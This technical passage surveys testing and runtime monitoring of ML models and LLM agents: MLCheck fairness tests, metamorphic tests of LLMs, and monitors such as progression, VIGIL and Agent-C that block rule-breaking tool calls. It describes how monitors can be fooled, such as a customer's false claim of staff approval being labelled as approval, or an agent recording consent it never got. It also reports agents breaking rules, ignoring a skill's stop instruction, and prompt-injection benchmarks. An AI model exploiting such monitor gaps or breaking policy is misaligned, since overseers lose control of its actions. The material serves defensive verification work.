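Random inputs can take a long time to find a violation. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion different inputs. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCHECK*, present a tool that uses an SMT solver to choose promising ones, although the model under test remains a black box. It works as follows:

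1. The user writes the property as an assumption about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs.
2. MLCheck runs the original model on random inputs and trains a simpler model to imitate its answers. This white-box model is a decision tree or a small neural network, and the tool can read all of its rules or parameters.
3. MLCheck translates the white-box model and the negated property into a formula. For a flip test, the formula contains two copies of the model, one for each applicant.
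4. The solver Z3 searches for values that satisfy the formula. Any solution is a counterexample for the imitation.
5. MLCheck runs the original model on the same inputs. If the original also violates the property, the inputs join the list of confirmed failures.
6. If the original behaves correctly, MLCheck adds its answers to the training data, retrains the imitation and searches again, up to a limit set by the user.

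The loan table above can serve as an example of a white-box model. When Sharma and Wehrheim used Z3 to check whether a longer contract could reduce the loan, it returned two applicants with an income of 30. The applicant with a contract length of 9 gets a high loan, and the one with a length of 10 gets a medium loan. The tool would then try this pair on the original model.

Every confirmed failure is real because the original model produced it. Finding no failures proves much less, since the original may violate the property on inputs where the imitation does not.

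An earlier version of the solver-based method tested 90 models for weak monotonicity, using at most about 1,000 tests per model. It found violations in 68 of them, compared with 58 for adaptive random testing, which spreads its inputs as widely as possible, and 42 for ordinary property-based testing with Hypothesis. Ten of the models were trained with LightGBM, which the researchers had set to produce only monotone models. Two of these still had violations, which only the solver-based method found. It missed violations in nine other models where at least one of the random methods found them. These models had learned their training data poorly, and the decision trees did not imitate them well.

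MLCheck's own evaluation covered 56 models and three kinds of property. For fairness, Sharma and colleagues compared MLCheck with two specialised tools, SG and AEQUITAS, in flip tests on gender. The table shows the average number of discriminatory pairs each tool found in models trained on a German credit dataset.

| Model under test | MLCheck with tree | MLCheck with network | SG | AEQUITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
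| Logistic regression | 145 | 79 | 63 | 63 |
| Decision tree | 396 | 18 | 239 | 19 |
| Naive Bayes | 3 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Random forest | 155 | 69 | 251 | 10 |
| Fairness-aware model 1 | 0 | 20 | could not run | could not run |
| Fairness-aware model 2 | 121 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The last two models came from training methods designed to prevent discrimination, and MLCheck found violations in both. Across this dataset and a second one on income, the better version of MLCheck found the most pairs for 10 of 12 models. The paper's text mentions only one exception, but in its tables SG is ahead for two models. A user does not know in advance which version will do better, and the version with a decision tree found more pairs than both rival tools for only seven models.

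The second kind of property concerned categories, such as "every actor is a person". MLCheck found violations in 17 of 36 tasks in at least some runs, and Hypothesis in 12. The third concerned networks with a hidden trigger, a pattern of pixels meant to make the network classify any image as a particular digit. The task was to find an image that contains the trigger but that the network classifies as a different digit. MLCheck with a network succeeded in all 32 tasks, while Hypothesis stopped with an error because it could not generate images containing the trigger. A custom generator that writes the trigger into every image would probably have avoided this error, so the result mainly shows the benefit of not needing one.

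MLCheck cannot test statistical properties such as equal approval rates, and Sharma and colleagues expect its solver to have difficulty with images of several thousand pixels.

### Failing inputs that could never occur

Some failures involve applicants who could not exist. The census data in several of these studies record family relationships, so changing only the sex of a married man produces a female "husband". *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that changing sensitive attributes can lead to unrealistic tests and false positives. The tester can change "husband" to "wife" as well, but it is harder to decide which other attributes to change. If the tester also lowers the income because women earn less on average, a lower score may reflect the lower income rather than the change of sex.

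MLCheck can restrict each value to the range found in the training data. Sharma and colleagues turned this option off in their comparisons, so some of the violations they counted may involve impossible applicants. Restricting each value's range also doesn't exclude impossible combinations, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of employment. Monjezi and colleagues instead trained generative models on real records to produce realistic combinations.

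Developers should write the rules for valid applicants into the generator before testing starts, so that nobody can dismiss a failure as unrealistic. Impossible applications may still reach the system through typing errors or fraud, so a separate test should check that the system rejects them.

### What 10,000 passed tests show

If all tests pass, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the generator draws each input independently and the model fails on a share p of the inputs that the generator can draw, weighted by how often it draws them. The probability that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. For 10,000 tests:

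(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If a model's true failure rate were above about 0.03%, it would pass 10,000 generated tests in a row less than one time in 20. For n passes with no failures, this limit is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million passes. If two of the 10,000 tests fail, the limit rises to about 0.063%. A developer who repairs the model after a failure needs new inputs for the next count, because the repair may fix only the inputs that failed.

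The limit applies only to the generator's distribution. Suppose a generator draws incomes evenly between $0 and $1,000,000, and the model fails for every income from $30,000 to $30,100. Only one generated applicant in 10,000 falls in this range, so there is a 37% chance that all 10,000 tests miss it. Real applicants often round their income to $30,000. If 1% of real applicants fall in this range, the model fails for 1% of them, more than 30 times the calculated limit.

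More tests from the same generator would probably reveal this fault, but they would not make the generated applicants resemble real ones. A tester can estimate the failure rate with a generator that imitates the lender's applicants, and look for faults with another that concentrates on boundaries and unusual cases. The calculation does not apply to MLCheck, because its solver does not draw inputs at random. Even a realistic generator becomes outdated if the lender attracts different customers, which is one reason to keep monitoring fairness during operation.

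### Language models and random answers

Relational properties also suit language models. For example, if an applicant explains a missed payment in different words, the model's recommendation should stay the same. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. About 18% of the roughly 560,000 tests failed. The researchers checked more than 900 failures by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Many of the false alarms came from the way the software changed the input, as when it misspelled "capital" so badly that the question lost its meaning.

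A model can pass such a test with a wrong answer. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong, often because it made a similar mistake both times. Failures can also be hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failing test of ordinary software points to a place in the code, while the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters.

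Language models often give different answers to the same input. In the study by Cho and colleagues, a relation that repeats the input unchanged failed in about 10% of tests. The relation that paraphrases the input failed in 17%, so randomness may explain much of that figure. The researchers consider randomness a minor concern because 62% of the failing cases failed again in most of ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. However, they did not rerun the passing cases, so nobody knows how many of those would fail if run again.

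A single run is therefore weak evidence. If the refund agent mishandles a certain request one time in five, it passes a single test of that request 80% of the time and ten tests in a row 11% of the time. By the same calculation as before, ten passes in a row only put an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate for that request, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 299.

Comparisons between two random answers need a different property. Openja and colleagues found that developers often use a tolerance to allow for small numerical differences, but a tolerance doesn't work for a decision to approve or reject. Suppose a language model approves an application 70% of the time, whether the application lists the applicant as male or female. Single runs of the two versions will disagree 42% of the time, even though the model treats them alike. The tester should instead run each version many times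 and compare the approval rates. With 100 runs of each, a gap at least as large as 70 approvals against 50 would arise by chance in about one of every 250 comparisons. A tester who repeats the comparison for 1,000 applicants should therefore expect about four such gaps even from a fair model.

### Tests written by language models

Language models now also write property-based tests, mostly for ordinary code. In the refund example, that code would include the payment tool and any program that blocks unapproved calls. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent examine 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports, and the researchers judged 56% of a sample of 50 to be valid, at a cost of about $10 per valid bug. One test required a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday. The test failed for some years, but the maintainers explained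 that the function intentionally used a different calendar. Someone who knows the subject therefore still has to check that the property is correct.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) measured how many of 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries such agents could find. The bugs were designed so that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger them. An agent had to read the documentation and write a generator that concentrates on inputs likely to trigger them. The models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta et al., November 2026) reported 88% on the same bugs with an agent based on Claude Opus 5.

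Shukla and colleagues also compared two sources of properties for 25 applications that AI agents had written. One testing agent derived its first properties from the written requirements before it looked at the code, while the other saw only the code. Together they found 169 likely bugs, as judged by a separate reviewing agent that also ran on Claude Opus 5. Both agents found 70 of these, the first alone found another 56, and the second alone found the remaining 43. The first agent was better at finding violations of the intended workflow, and the second at finding inputs that the software could not handle.

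For compliance, properties should come from the legal or policy text. If a shop's software wrongly counts a customer's message as staff approval, tests derived from the code may treat this as the intended rule, but a test derived from the refund policy can expose the error. The agent that started from the requirements also kept a plain-language list of its properties, which an assessor can compare with the policy without reading code.

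## Monitoring a running system against rules about order and time

A monitor checks what the system does with real inputs, whereas property-based tests use generated ones. In the shop, the monitor compares the trace of messages and tool calls with the refund policy as the trace grows.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

The monitor reports a rule as violated if no continuation of the trace can satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation does, and undecided otherwise.

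A monitor cannot try out every continuation. Alamdari and colleagues instead use formula progression, which rewrites the rule after each event into what the rest of the run must satisfy. If p and q are simple facts, such as "refund issued", the rewriting works as follows:

| Formula | What it becomes after an event |
|---|---|
| always p | "false" if p is false at this event, otherwise unchanged |
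| eventually p | "true" if p is true at this event, otherwise unchanged |
| p until q | "true" if q is true at this event; otherwise unchanged if p is true, and "false" if p is false |
| next p | p |

If the whole formula becomes "true", the rule is satisfied, and if it becomes "false", the rule is violated. Anything else means undecided.

The refund rule is ((¬refund) U approval) ∨ □¬refund. Its two parts are joined by "or", so one true part is enough. In a run that complies, the monitor rewrites it three times:

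| Event | (¬refund) U approval | □¬refund | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer requests a refund | unchanged | unchanged | undecided |
| A staff member approves it | true | unchanged | satisfied |
| The agent issues the refund | true | false | satisfied |

If the agent issues the refund straight after the request, both parts become "false" at that event, and the verdict is "violated". The monitor keeps a separate copy of the formula for each order.

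Most monitors compile the rules into a state machine before the run. Progression, which updates the rules as events arrive, keeps each rule separate and readable. The monitor can therefore report which rule was broken and which events changed it, and an operator can add a rule without rebuilding the monitor.

Once a formula becomes "false" it stays false, so the basic monitor reports only the first violation. Alamdari and colleagues also use a version that restores the original formula after each violation or satisfaction, which lets an auditor count violations. This version can report a false violation of the refund rule. When the approval arrives, it satisfies the rule and the monitor restores the formula. If "approval" is true only at that moment, the monitor treats the refund that follows as unapproved. The developer can avoid this by defining the fact as "an approval exists for this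 order", which stays true at every later step.

Progression can also report a violation too late. Suppose a policy requires a chat to always stay open and to eventually close. No run can do both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But progression rewrites the two requirements separately and returns "undecided" until the chat closes. Such cases are rare in real specifications, and a check for contradictory rules before release would find them.

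### Why "every invoice is eventually paid" stays undecided

The formula for this rule is □(invoice → ◇payment). When an invoice arrives, progression turns it into ◇payment ∧ □(invoice → ◇payment), which means that a payment is now due and the rule still applies to later invoices. When the payment arrives, the original formula returns. (If several invoices can be open at once, each needs its own copy, or one payment would settle them all.)

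The formula never becomes "false" because the rule has no deadline, and it never becomes "true" because another invoice could arrive and remain unpaid. A company that never pays therefore gets the same verdict as one that pays within a day.

The rewritten formula is more useful here than the verdict because it shows that a payment is outstanding. The monitor can also record when the payment became outstanding, so an auditor can sort the open obligations by age.

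Agents usually work on tasks that end, so a monitor can check "eventually" rules at the end of the task instead of adding a deadline. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does this, and checks all other rules before each tool call. This works well for a rule such as "close every file you open", but less well for the invoice rule, because a task may end long before the payment is due.

Elkoussy and Perez also combine the verdicts into a score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the agent obeyed. Such a score is useful for training, but it can hide a serious breach. If the rule to check the customer's identity has one tenth of the total weight, an agent that never checks can still score 0.9.

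### When a language model labels the events

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound, meaning that once it reports "violated" or "satisfied", no later events can change that verdict. The proof assumes a perfect labelling function, which identifies every relevant fact and adds no false ones. If the labels are wrong, the monitor can give a wrong verdict even though its logic is correct. For example, if a customer writes "your colleague already agreed to this" and a language model labels the message as a staff approval, the monitor reports the refund rule as satisfied, and the refund goes through. If the model misses a real approval, the monitor raises a false alarm.

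The researchers measured how often language models label correctly in three simulated environments:

- In Trucks, the agent delivers 20 packages. It must deliver certain packages before others and may load some of them only once.
- In TextWorld, it cooks a meal. It must examine each item immediately after taking it, and may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.
- In ScienceWorld, it measures temperatures. It must walk through a door immediately after opening it, and must measure a substance before putting it in a box.

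None of these rules comes from a law, but they have the same structure as many legal and company rules.

| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Every model got more than one label in five wrong in Trucks, although Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective at labelling. The largest models did no better there than the smallest, so the cause may be the task or the instructions rather than the models' ability. Even with 98% of labels correct and independent errors, a monitor that reads 50 labels has a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong one, but not every wrong label changes a verdict. Developers should therefore take facts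 from tool records wherever they can, and use a language model only when a fact appears nowhere but in the text.

### Language models as judges of order

Instead of writing a formula, many developers ask a language model to read the log and list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared these language-model judges with their own method, in which a language model only labels the events and progression is used to check whether their order is allowed. They scored each method over 40 runs, using logs produced by several language-model agents. Some judges received only the rules, some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some received the examples plus a correct list of the facts at every step.

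The combination had the highest F1 score in all three environments. Even with small labelling models, it did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct facts did not reliably improve their performance, so their errors must have come partly from misjudging the order of events and not only from failing to recognise them.

The comparison favors the monitor, because the reference verdicts came from the same monitor with perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an ambiguous rule differently from the formula lost points, even if its interpretation was reasonable.

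A second experiment removed the labelling problem. The researchers generated lists of unrelated observations, such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked a model whether event A occurred and B came later. The observations were random, so the model couldn't assume that B would probably follow A, as it might with an invoice and a payment. Half the lists satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

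The distance between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. The smaller models' accuracy began to fall at about 10 steps and dropped almost to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate on this simple rule but became less accurate on one with 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step described more objects. Rewording the rule more precisely, or adding the formula, did not reliably help. The lists became longer as the distance grew, so part of the decline may come from the amount of text.

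The study used the six models in the table and GPT-4o mini. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The judges also had no tools, while a current agent could write a short program to check the log, in effect building a monitor. The scores are therefore a poor guide to today's judges. Progression's more lasting advantage is that its verdict does not depend on how far apart the events are.

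### Predicting a violation three steps ahead

A monitor can also estimate whether a violation is coming. At each step, Alamdari and colleagues had the agent's language model generate several possible continuations, each three steps long, and ran the monitor on all of them. If too large a share ended in a violation, the system intervened in one of three ways:

- It generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
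- It added the remaining part of the rule, in plain language, to the agent's instructions.
- It took the next action from a second copy of the model, which had instructions to obey the rules but no task to complete.

The researchers ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced the violation rate, and the agents completed about as much of their tasks as before. No single intervention was best everywhere, so a developer would have to test them on its own agent. The researchers deliberately chose agents that break rules fairly often, and the interventions have less room to improve agents that break fewer.

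The predictions are approximate because the simulated continuations include no new outside input. For the refund agent, this would mean predicting its next three actions without the customer's replies. The model also ran at a higher randomness setting for the predictions than for the real actions, so the predicted violation rate may differ from the agent's actual rate.

### Checking a proposed action with an SMT solver

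To prevent a violation, a monitor has to check an action before the system carries it out. It can do this by adding the proposed action to the trace as if it had already happened. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with an SMT solver to guard agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as "validate a file before releasing it", but usually nothing enforces them.

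VIGIL converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. A language model translates the documentation into formal rules. When the agent proposes an action, VIGIL sends the solver Z3 one query for each rule, containing the recorded events, the proposed action and the conditions the rule places on them. If these contradict each other, the action would break the rule, and VIGIL blocks it.

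Suppose the only refund a staff member has approved is for order 18, and the agent proposes a refund for order 17. The rule requires an earlier approval with the same order number, so the query has no solution. The solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Here the core contains only the condition on the proposed refund, so VIGIL can identify that refund as the offending event, even if the trace contains hundreds of other events.

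Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with a language-model judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 and with AgentSpec and Progent, which decide on one proposed call at a time.

| System | Violating runs detected, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

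VIGIL detected 95.8% of the runs that contained violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were real (its precision). Precision depends heavily on how common violations are, and in this test almost half the runs contained one. If 1% of a company's runs broke a rule, the same error rates would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones in 10,000 runs, a precision of about 9%.

VIGIL's advantage over the judge also depends on the rules. AgentDojo is a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads, and a single action is usually enough to detect a violation. VIGIL's F1 score on it was 94.2%, and the judge's was 94.1%.

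VIGIL's errors came from the steps before the solver. In one missed violation, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace. In one false alarm, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment. Removing the step that identifies the arguments of each call lowered recall to 63.9%.

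Checking a run took 4.4 seconds on average. The translation took 4.1 seconds of this and the solver less than 0.3, so a company that stores the translated rules can avoid most of the delay.

The researchers also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, replacing the external tools with harmless substitutes. It raised 44 alarms, of which they confirmed 34. In one case, a skill from the software company Databricks told agents to stop if a certain program was missing or outdated. The version check did not return the expected result, but the agent continued.

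### Preventing a violation while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes earlier than VIGIL. While the language model is writing a tool call, Agent-C checks whether the call would comply. If it would not, Agent-C discards the text back to the last acceptable point and has the model write something else. This requires the probability of every possible next word or word fragment. Commercial providers do not release all of these, so for models such as GPT-5, Agent-C rejects the complete call and asks for another.

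VIGIL's query covers only past events and the proposed one, whereas Agent-C's solver checks whether any continuation of those events could satisfy the rules. Agent-C therefore blocks exactly those calls that would make the verdict "violated". If the solver cannot find an answer within two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks for outstanding duties and ends the run with an error if there are any. It can therefore guarantee that the agent never issues a refund before approval, but not that a customer eventually gets an answer.

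Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the run compliant with the formal rules. They tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy.

| Model and setting | Obeyed the policy without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
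|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every model obeyed the policy in every task, including 34 further tasks in which a simulated customer tried to make the agent break it. The proof predicts this result, so the completion rates are more informative. Enforcement did not reduce the number of completed tasks, and it helped the weakest model most. For Qwen3-32B, the average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

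The 100% figure still depends on correct labels. Agent-C can look up some facts in the shop's database, such as whether a refund goes to the original payment method. But when the policy requires the customer's consent, the agent records it by calling a special tool. If the agent calls this tool without the customer's agreement, the trace complies with the formal rule even though the agent has broken the policy. A safer design would take the consent from a button that only the customer can press.

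### Measuring how close a system is to breaking a rule

Signal temporal logic, which handles continuous measurements, can express how far a run stays within a rule's limit as a degree of satisfaction. For the rule that the taxiing aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line, the degree is the smallest distance to the limit during the run, counted as negative if the aircraft crosses the limit. If the aircraft drifts at most 6.5 metres from the centre line, the degree is 1.5 metres, and if it drifts to 9 metres, the degree is −1 metre. More generally, "always" takes the smallest degree over time and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger.

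The same calculation can turn the German distance rule into a live monitor in a self-driving car. With the values that Maierhofer and colleagues chose, a car travelling at 30 m/s behind another at the same speed needs a gap of about 11 metres. A 20-metre gap leaves a margin of about 9 metres. If the vehicle ahead slows to 28 m/s, the required gap rises to almost 17 metres and the margin shrinks to about 3. The gap also starts to close by 2 metres every second, so if neither vehicle changes speed again, the margin will be gone in less than two seconds.

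The margin gives the controller time to brake before the car breaks the rule, whereas a true-or-false monitor would report nothing until the rule was broken. When another vehicle cuts in, the rule allows the car three seconds to restore the distance, so the monitor also has to store the time the manoeuvre began.

Labelling errors affect these rules too, in the form of measurement errors. If the sensors' reading of the gap can be off by a metre, a measured margin of half a metre does not prove that the car complies.

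### Predicting the margin with a statistical guarantee

The calculation for the two cars assumes constant speeds, which real traffic rarely provides. A neural network can make better predictions, but a prediction alone gives no indication of how wrong it might be. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, add a guarantee with a statistical method called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

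1. Train a network on recorded runs to predict how a run will continue.
2. Take other recorded runs, the calibration runs. For each, subtract the actual degree of satisfaction from the predicted one. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest. For 95% confidence and n calibration runs, choose the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the safety margin C.
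4. In operation, report that the system will comply only if the predicted degree is greater than C.

With 200 calibration runs, C is the 191st result, say 1.2 metres for the taxiing aircraft. The monitor can then report compliance if the network predicts that the aircraft will stay at least 1.5 metres inside the limit, but not if it predicts 0.9 metres, although the aircraft may well stay on the taxiway in that case too.

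The guarantee holds because the error in a new run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration errors, so it exceeds C at most 5% of the time. This is true even if the network predicts badly, although C is then large and the monitor can rarely report compliance. But the new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so if the developer calibrated the monitor only in dry weather, the guarantee does not cover rain.

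The researchers tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required the aircraft to stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the prediction error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested two neural networks that steer a simulated car through a long left turn. One rule limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the other required it to return promptly after drifting. With 200 calibration runs for each network, the error stayed within C in 95, 95, 98 and 92 of 100 test runs. The target was 95, and a method that met it exactly would still score 92 or lower about one time in eight.

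Lindemann and colleagues also report that in at most 2 of each 100 test runs, the monitor predicted a degree above C but the system did not comply. The monitor therefore rarely gave false reassurance. The other 98 to 100 runs include all those where the predicted degree was not above C, so the counts do not measure how often the monitor failed to recognise a safe run.

Two limits of the guarantee matter to a provider that uses it as evidence. It is an average over all runs, so if 4% of trips take place in fog, the predictions could be too optimistic on every foggy trip and still meet the 95% target. It also covers only a single prediction, made at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that makes 20 predictions during a trip, and may be wrong on at most 5% of trips, needs 99.75% confidence for each prediction, which raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 399.

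### Monitoring fairness over many decisions

A lender may have to show that its model approves applicants from two groups at similar rates. The monitor has to estimate these rates from many decisions and allow for chance, but it can still report one of the three verdicts. If the lender sets a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference, the rule is violated when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above 5, satisfied when the whole interval lies within the limit, and undecided otherwise.

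| Observed approval rates | Decisions per group | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 100 | −3.1 to 23.1 | undecided |
| 70% and 60% | 1,000 | 5.8 to 14.2 | violated |
| 70% and 68% | 1,000 | −2.1 to 6.1 | undecided |
| 70% and 68% | 10,000 | 0.7 to 3.3 | satisfied |

Unlike the verdicts on the refund rule, these verdicts can be wrong by chance, and later decisions can change them. The risk of error grows if the monitor recalculates the interval after every decision and raises an alarm the first time the interval lies above the limit. A simple remedy is to schedule ten checks in advance and use 99.5% intervals, which keeps the total risk at or below 5%. The interval in the second row then widens, running from 4.0 to 16.0 points, so the verdict is still undecided. At the same approval rates, the monitor would need about 1,420 decisions per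 group to establish the violation.

An average over all past decisions can also hide new discrimination. If a lender retrains its model after 10,000 fair decisions and the new model discriminates, the average will barely change for some time. The monitor should therefore start a new count after each retraining and track the most recent decisions separately. It also needs data on which group each applicant belongs to. A lender that doesn't record this has to estimate it, which raises the labelling problem again.

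## Runtime contracts and the response when one is broken

When a monitor reports a violation, someone has to find out which component caused it, and the system has to respond before harm occurs. Runtime contracts help with both because they set conditions for individual components and specify how the system responds when each condition is broken.

### From preconditions to assume-guarantee contracts

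In ordinary software, a contract can contain three kinds of condition. For the shop's payment tool, they might be:

- **Precondition**, which must hold when another program calls the tool: the order exists and the refund is more than zero.
- **Postcondition**, which must hold when the tool finishes: the customer has received exactly that amount.
- **Invariant**, which must hold before and after every call: total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid.

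If the precondition fails, the calling program is at fault. If the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the tool is at fault.

An assume-guarantee contract applies the same division to a component that keeps interacting with its surroundings. It consists of an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G about the component, and the component satisfies the contract if A → G holds in every run. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three results:

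| Assumption | Guarantee | Result | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | kept or broken | idle | in the environment |
| kept | kept | active | no fault found |
| kept | broken | fail | in the component |

Suppose the contract for TaxiNet assumes daylight and a clean lens, and guarantees a position estimate within 1 metre of the truth. If the estimate is 3 metres off at noon with a clean lens, the network has failed. If the same error occurs at night, the contract does not apply, and an assessor should ask why the system was running. The aircraft is in equal danger in both cases, so the system also needs a response to a broken assumption. The assessor should also check how often the assumptions are broken, since a developer can excuse a poor component by assuming almost perfect conditions.

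Contracts can also trace a failure through several components. In an example by Graebener and colleagues, one component receives a number i between 0 and 2 and must output a number o with o + i ≤ 3. The next component accepts any o up to 5 and must output o′ with o + 2o′ ≥ 6. Since o is at most 3 − i, the two together guarantee:

2o′ ≥ 6 − o ≥ 3 + i

Suppose a log shows i = 1, o = 4 and o′ = 1. The final output should have been at least 2. The second component produced this output but kept its contract, because 4 is an acceptable input and 4 + 2 = 6. The first component broke its contract, because 4 + 1 is more than 3.

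In a large system, the researchers' software identifies which component conditions each system guarantee depends on, so an engineer has to check only those conditions. The method requires the log to contain intermediate values such as o, and it cannot detect a faulty component until the fault breaks a guarantee of the whole system.

### Conditions on what a network receives

Developers write a network's runtime contracts as conditions on things they can measure, starting with the inputs. A contract cannot require the correct answer because nobody knows it while the network is running.

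*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) adds 15 contracts to Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. In one example, a faulty program for recognising handwritten digits ran without crashing but reached only 9.78% accuracy in training, about the same as guessing. A correct version reaches about 99%. One of the program's three bugs was that the developer had not scaled the pixel values from the range 0 to 255 down to the range 0 to 1. The new precondition stops the program if the largest and smallest training values differ by more than 2, and displays an instruction to divide by 255.

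The contracts caught 259 bugs in 272 faulty programs and added about 15% to the running time. They also raised false alarms in 18 of 257 correct programs, which the researchers attribute to randomness in training. For example, the postcondition against overfitting, where a network memorises its training data, reports a violation if the error on held-out data rises even once between two passes through the training data while the training error does not. The precondition on pixel values also has a gap, since it would accept data between 1,000 and 1,001.

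These contracts check how a developer trains a network, not how the finished network behaves. A deployed system can also check for unacceptable input values, which *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) found to be the main cause of contract violations in machine-learning libraries. For example, a credit-scoring system whose model was trained on adults under 90 could refuse to process an application that gives the age as 180.

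Other preconditions are harder to guess. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) derives them from the trained network. Its tool, DeepInfer, starts with a condition on the output and works backwards through the layers to a condition on each input. In operation, it counts how many of these conditions a new input violates and compares the count with the usual number in validation data. On the more accurate networks in a set of 29, it distinguished correct from incorrect predictions with a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier tool. The backward calculation is approximate, so a violation is a warning and does not prove that the prediction is wrong.

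Ranges are of little use for images, because a foggy picture and a clear one can contain the same pixel values. A contract can instead require that the input resemble the training data. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend detectors that measure this resemblance as a stand-in for correctness. They cite medical networks that found fewer polyps when the hospital or the lighting changed. Developers can test a detector by altering images and checking whether it flags them, which is easier than testing the network under every possible condition. But a network can be wrong about a familiar input, so resemblance works better as an assumption in the contract than as evidence that the guarantee holds.

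### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong a network's estimate may be, and connects that limit to the safety of the vehicle. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that gives a set of acceptable estimates M(x) for each true state x. Given a set R of safe states, the contract must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state in R, and in every environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
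- **Correctness:** in every state in R, any estimate in M(x) leads the controller to a command that keeps the vehicle in R.

If correctness and conformance both hold and the vehicle starts in R, it never leaves R. Engineers can prove correctness from models of the controller and the vehicle, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues derived what TaxiNet must get right. Conformance involves the camera and the network, so engineers have to test it on data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used such contracts to find the conditions in which an aircraft can land safely and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The method can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

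During operation, nobody knows the true state x, so a program cannot look up M(x) and check the estimate against it. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the map. For an estimate y, they calculate the set of all true states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

Suppose the contract allows errors of up to 5 metres in the distance to the vehicle ahead. An estimate of 20 metres then means the true distance is between 15 and 25 metres. If some of these distances are too risky, the system gives the controller the riskiest, 15 metres, so the car brakes earlier. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly calculates an error bound from the perceived value and passes that bound to the controller.

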